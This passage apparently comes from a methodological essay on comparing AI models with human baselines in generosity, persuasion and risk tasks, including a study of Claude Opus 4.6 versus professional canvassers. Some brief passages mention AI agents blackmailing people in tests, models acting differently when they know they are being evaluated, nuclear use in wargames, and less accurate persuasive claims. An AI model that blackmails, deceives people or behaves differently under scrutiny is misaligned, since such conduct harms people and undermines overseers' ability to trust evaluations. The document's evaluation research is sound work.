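Naming a charity made people more generous, but it did not make the game better at predicting who would donate later. People who later gave the collector nothing had given €1.96 on average in the second version. The correlation between gifts in the game and later donations rose sharply only when people had earned the money, and the average gift was then 18 points lower. That change is larger than the 10-point change from adding a dollar to an online dictator game, although different groups played the two versions. A human baseline for how a model handles someone's wages should therefore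 come from people who earned the money they are dividing.

Unannounced field tests go further, because people don't know that anyone is studying them. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes a test of sports-card dealers that List had published in 2006. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, even though the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to the dealers' stalls at a card show. When the dealers thought that nobody would check a card's quality, or did not expect to see the buyer again, a higher offer hardly improved the card. The laboratory results therefore overstated how fairly the dealers behaved at work.

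Field tests also have limits. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez arranged five situations for people leaving their laboratory. In these, 88% of people helped to carry boxes and 70% lent a stranger their phone. When asked for money, 58% gave to a children's charity but only 33% gave to an environmental one. A single field test, like a single game, therefore doesn't measure human generosity in general. People in field tests also haven't agreed to take part, so researchers can't ethically stage a nuclear crisis or a serious temptation to commit blackmail.

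The equivalent for a model is to study what it does in ordinary use, which also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness. The company that runs the model is usually best placed to do this.

### Fundraising for real donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI model with a human baseline on a real outcome, donations to charity. Participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to that charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the model raised donations by 21.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6).

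The donors gave up real money, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Low pay is therefore unlikely to explain the canvassers' weaker results. But Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a £1 donation is a low stake, and persuading someone to give £20 a month may be much harder. About four and a half months later, when the participants received another £1 to divide, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

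In three related experiments, the researchers measured how far a conversation moved people's views on British policy. They compared AI models with several groups of people.

| Human persuaders | Shift in views, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
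| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Replacing ordinary crowdworkers with coached, well-paid debaters halved the AI's lead. The unrestricted models averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted comparison is the right one for predicting what a chatbot can do, since real chatbots have no such limit, but the restricted one better tests whether the AI's arguments are more convincing message for message.

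These experiments measure skill at persuasion rather than disposition. The researchers told the model to persuade and paid people to do the same, so the results don't show how readily either would pressure someone unprompted. Their fact-checks come a little closer to measuring disposition. On average, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, though a false claim isn't necessarily a deliberate lie.

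### Whether laboratory behaviour predicts field behaviour

Real money does not remove every difference between a laboratory and the world. Levitt and List express the problem as a formula for a person's satisfaction, or utility:

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action and v is the stakes. W is the value of the money the person gains, and M is the moral benefit or cost of the action, which also depends on social norms (n) and how closely others are watching (s). Higher stakes make a selfish act more tempting through W, but they can also raise its moral cost in M because the act does more harm. The formula is therefore consistent both with dictators giving away a smaller share of a larger sum and with employees being more likely to return a fuller wallet.

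Levitt and List argue that scrutiny makes people in laboratories unusually considerate. In one dictator game they cite (Hoffman and colleagues, 1994), 46% of people gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions. When the experimenter could not find out who had given what, only 16% did. Two other teams collected data that cast doubt on this result. But if Levitt and List are right, even a laboratory baseline with well-paid participants will make people look too generous, and an AI model will seem less generous by comparison than it should.

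The economist Colin Camerer defended laboratory experiments in reply. According to a summary in *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), he counted more than 20 studies in which laboratory and field results were comparable and only two in which they differed greatly. Al-Ubaydli and List responded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that there were still too few field experiments linking the two settings to support strong conclusions.

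Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez followed the same people from the laboratory into the field. They calculated 48 correlations between choices in social preference games and behaviour in five field situations. Only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), the published version of the study, also concluded that the games explain field behaviour poorly. Wang and Navarro-Martínez report that a meta-analysis in that paper found an average correlation of 0.14 across the literature, with 39.7% of the correlations significant.

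The experiment is weaker evidence than the count of one in 48 suggests. Each situation had 44 to 73 participants, so a test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value was at least 0.3 to 0.4. An average correlation of 0.14 would usually have been missed. But even a real correlation of that size would predict little, since it would explain only about 2% (0.14²) of the variation between people.

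The much higher correlation of 0.65 in the most realistic dictator game shows that laboratory behaviour can predict field behaviour when the two situations are alike. The improvement did not extend to interest in volunteering, as the same game had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether people later looked at information about it. Donations to the collector and interest in volunteering were also unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The lack of a link between a game and a field situation may therefore reflect how much people vary from one situation to the next, rather than a defect specific to laboratories.

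All these correlations concern which people are generous, but most comparisons with AI use the human average. A game could predict individuals badly and still get the average right, if the people who give more than the game predicts balance those who give less. Researchers who need only an average should therefore compare laboratory and field averages, as List did with the card dealers.

In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) has since objected to treating field experiments as a replacement for laboratory ones, arguing that each type estimates a different quantity, so their results need not agree. A laboratory allows close control over what causes a change in behaviour, while an unannounced field test measures behaviour in one real market. For a comparison with AI, laboratory data therefore suit questions about why people and models respond differently, and field data suit questions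 about how much they would differ in a particular job.

### When real stakes are impossible

Economists who estimate the value of clean air or endangered species can rarely make people pay for them, so they have developed ways to make hypothetical answers more realistic. The best known is the cheap-talk script, which warns people about hypothetical bias before they answer. Taylor and Cummings (1999) introduced it to valuation surveys in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*. Koford, in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, describes their script as eight paragraphs that explain the bias and urge people to avoid it.

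The original script worked well, but later results have varied. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20% on average. In a typical survey without a corrective technique, people state 1.58 times what they would pay. A 20% cut would lower that factor to 1.26, removing a little more than half of the typical overstatement. In some experiments, the script worked only for people asked about larger payments.

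A second method is to ask people how certain they are of their answer, and count only the confident ones as willing to pay. In their earlier meta-analysis, Penn and Hu found that this reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 99%, but that average can hide large errors in both directions. In Koford's study, the method cut stated values to between a quarter and a third of their original level. For a typical survey, the right correction would cut them to 63% (1 ÷ 1.58). Unless the bias in Koford's survey was unusually large, the adjustment was much too big.

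The main difficulty is deciding how certain people must be for their "yes" to count. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say that they would donate. Of these, 45 rate their certainty at 7 or more out of 10, 30 rate it at 8 or more, and 20 rate it at 9 or more. If 30 people would really donate, a cut-off of 8 gives the right figure. But a researcher with no data on real donations can't know that, and could report anything from 20% to 45%, depending on the cut-off.

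Researchers can also tell people that their answers may affect a real decision, such as whether a government protects a forest. Economists call this consequentiality. Penn and Hu's earlier analysis found that methods of this kind reduced the gap by 95%. The statement has to be true and people have to believe it, so the method can't be used for most games about dividing money. It can also create a new bias, because someone who wants the forest protected and expects others to pay has a reason to exaggerate its value.

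These methods need care outside surveys of what people would pay. A script has to state which way people are likely to err, and nobody knows which way that is for nuclear decisions. Warning players that people are usually too aggressive in wargames would probably make them hold back, whether or not the warning was true, and the lower rate of nuclear use would then reflect the script.

Researchers also have to decide whether to show the AI model the script. A warning might change its answer for reasons unrelated to hypothetical bias. The simplest solution is to run the model with and without the script. If its answers barely differ, the choice doesn't matter, but if they differ a lot, the researchers should report both comparisons.

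### Varying the stakes for people and models together

A comparison at one level of stakes gives a single gap, which may not hold at another level. A better design gives people and models the same task at several levels and also compares how quickly their choices change. One way to analyse a dictator game of this kind is to fit the equation:

gift = α + β × log₁₀(sum) + γ × AI + δ × AI × log₁₀(sum)

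The variable AI is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The slope β is the change in people's gifts, in percentage points, when the sum becomes ten times larger, and δ is how much more or less the model's gifts change. The gap between the model and people at any sum is γ + δ × log₁₀(sum).

For example, suppose people give 28% of $10 and 22% of $1,000, while a model gives 34% of both. People's gifts fall by 3 points for each tenfold increase and the model's don't change, so β is −3, and γ and δ are both 3. The gap is 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 points at $10 and 3 + 3 × 3 = 12 points at $1,000. The equation would give a gap of 18 points at $100,000, but only by assuming that the trend continues far beyond the data. It would also poorly describe a model like Claude Opus 4.1, whose ultimatum offers rose and then fell as the sum grew.

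If the budget allows, some people should make the same choices hypothetically. The table adds an invented model to Holt and Laury's results from Virginia. More safe choices mean more caution.

| | Original payoffs | 20 times larger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, hypothetical | 5.6 | 5.7 | +0.1 |
| People, real | 5.7 | 6.7 | +1.0 |
| Invented model | 6.2 | 6.3 | +0.1 |

The model responds to larger payoffs just as unpaid people do, so a study with only unpaid people would conclude that the model resembles humans but is slightly more careful. Adding a paid group shows that people become more careful as real payoffs grow, while the model does not.

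Slopes are harder to estimate than levels. In an experiment with two sizes of stakes, detecting a difference in slopes takes about four times as many participants as detecting a difference of the same size between people and a model. Extra model runs are cheap, so the limit will normally be the number of paid participants. Repeating one prompt thousands of times doesn't replace varying its wording, because the repeated runs share whatever is peculiar about that prompt. If switching between two wordings changes the model's gifts more than a hundredfold increase in the sum does, its slope is weak evidence of how it responds to stakes.

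### Bounds on the true gap

When neither side can face real stakes, researchers can still work out which conclusions the data support. Let G be the observed gap, A_T − H_L. Rearranging the error formula gives the gap of interest:

A_D − H_R = G − (A_T − A_D) + (H_L − H_R)

Suppose that the human shift, H_L − H_R, lies between a and b, and the model's shift, A_T − A_D, lies between c and d. The true gap is smallest when the model's shift is as large as possible and the human shift is as small as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

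G − d + a ≤ A_D − H_R ≤ G − c + b

If a model gives 10 points more than people in a hypothetical game, then G = 10. Evidence from paid games suggests that people would give 0 to 12 points less if the money were real, so a = 0 and b = 12. The result depends on how much the model might change between the test and real use.

| Model's shift (c to d) | Smallest true gap | Largest true gap | Does the sign survive? |
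|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 10 − 5 + 0 = 5 | 10 + 5 + 12 = 27 | Yes |
| −20 to 20 | 10 − 20 + 0 = −10 | 10 + 20 + 12 = 42 | No |

In the first row, the model is more generous than people whatever the exact shifts, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. In the second row, the model could be either more or less generous than people.

A positive gap stays positive as long as d is less than G + a, which is 10 in this example. Researchers can therefore report a break-even point instead of defending a particular range. The finding that this model is more generous holds unless it gives at least 10 points less in use than in the test. Readers can then judge whether a shift that large is plausible.

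The same calculation works for published results. ChatGPT-4 gave 50% in the dictator game and the classroom players gave 26%, so G is 24. If people would give 19% to 24% of $1,000, the human shift is between 2 and 7 points. With the smaller shift, the break-even point is 24 + 2 = 26, so ChatGPT-4 would have been more generous than people dividing $1,000 unless its gifts were at least 26 points lower in actual use. Llama 3.3's ultimatum offers fell by more than that, 72 points, when it advised a person instead of deciding for itself.

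Researchers can take the range for people from experiments that compare paid and unpaid versions of a similar choice. For the model, they can vary the wording, the model's role and whether the prompt calls the situation real, and use the largest changes in each direction. This assumes that real use differs from the main test no more than those variations do, which nobody can guarantee.

The bounds also need to allow for chance. If the 95% confidence interval for G is 6 to 14, the lower bound in the first row of the table becomes 6 − 5 + 0 = 1, which is only just positive. Ordinary confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they ignore how much results depend on the way researchers design and analyse a study. List cites work by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) in which allowing for this roughly doubled the width of the intervals. Doubling the width here gives an interval for G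 of 2 to 18, so the lower bound becomes 2 − 5 + 0 = −3 and the sign is no longer certain.

There are no paid experiments on nuclear decisions from which to take a and b. If people use nuclear weapons in 10% of games, the real rate can be at most 10 points lower, so b is at most 10. The real rate could be much higher, so a depends on judgement. If a model uses nuclear weapons in 30% of the same games, the gap between the model and people is 20 points. If nobody thinks leaders would use them in more than 15% of such crises, a is 10 − 15 = −5, and the break-even point is 20 − 5 = 15 points.

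### What to report about a baseline

Many benchmarks have no human baseline to correct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counted 146 that compare models with people and 305 that don't. In the audit for *HumanVQA*, 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a numerical score. It covered recruitment, setting and screen details, but had no separate field for participants' pay.

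The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe what resources people had during the test and to justify any difference between the statistics used for people and for the model. Those items suit tests of skill. A comparison of generosity, honesty or aggression should also state:

- what people could gain or lose, and the chance that a given choice would count
- whether anyone else's gains or losses were real, and whether participants believed it
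- whether people had earned the money or received it from the experimenter
- what stakes the prompt described to the model, and how many wordings the researchers tried
- how large a shift in the model or in people would reverse the result

If there is no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. A report on blackmail by AI agents could include experts' estimates of how often employees would do the same. These estimates would need wide ranges, because people were bad at forecasting the results of the electric shock and reasoning puzzle experiments.
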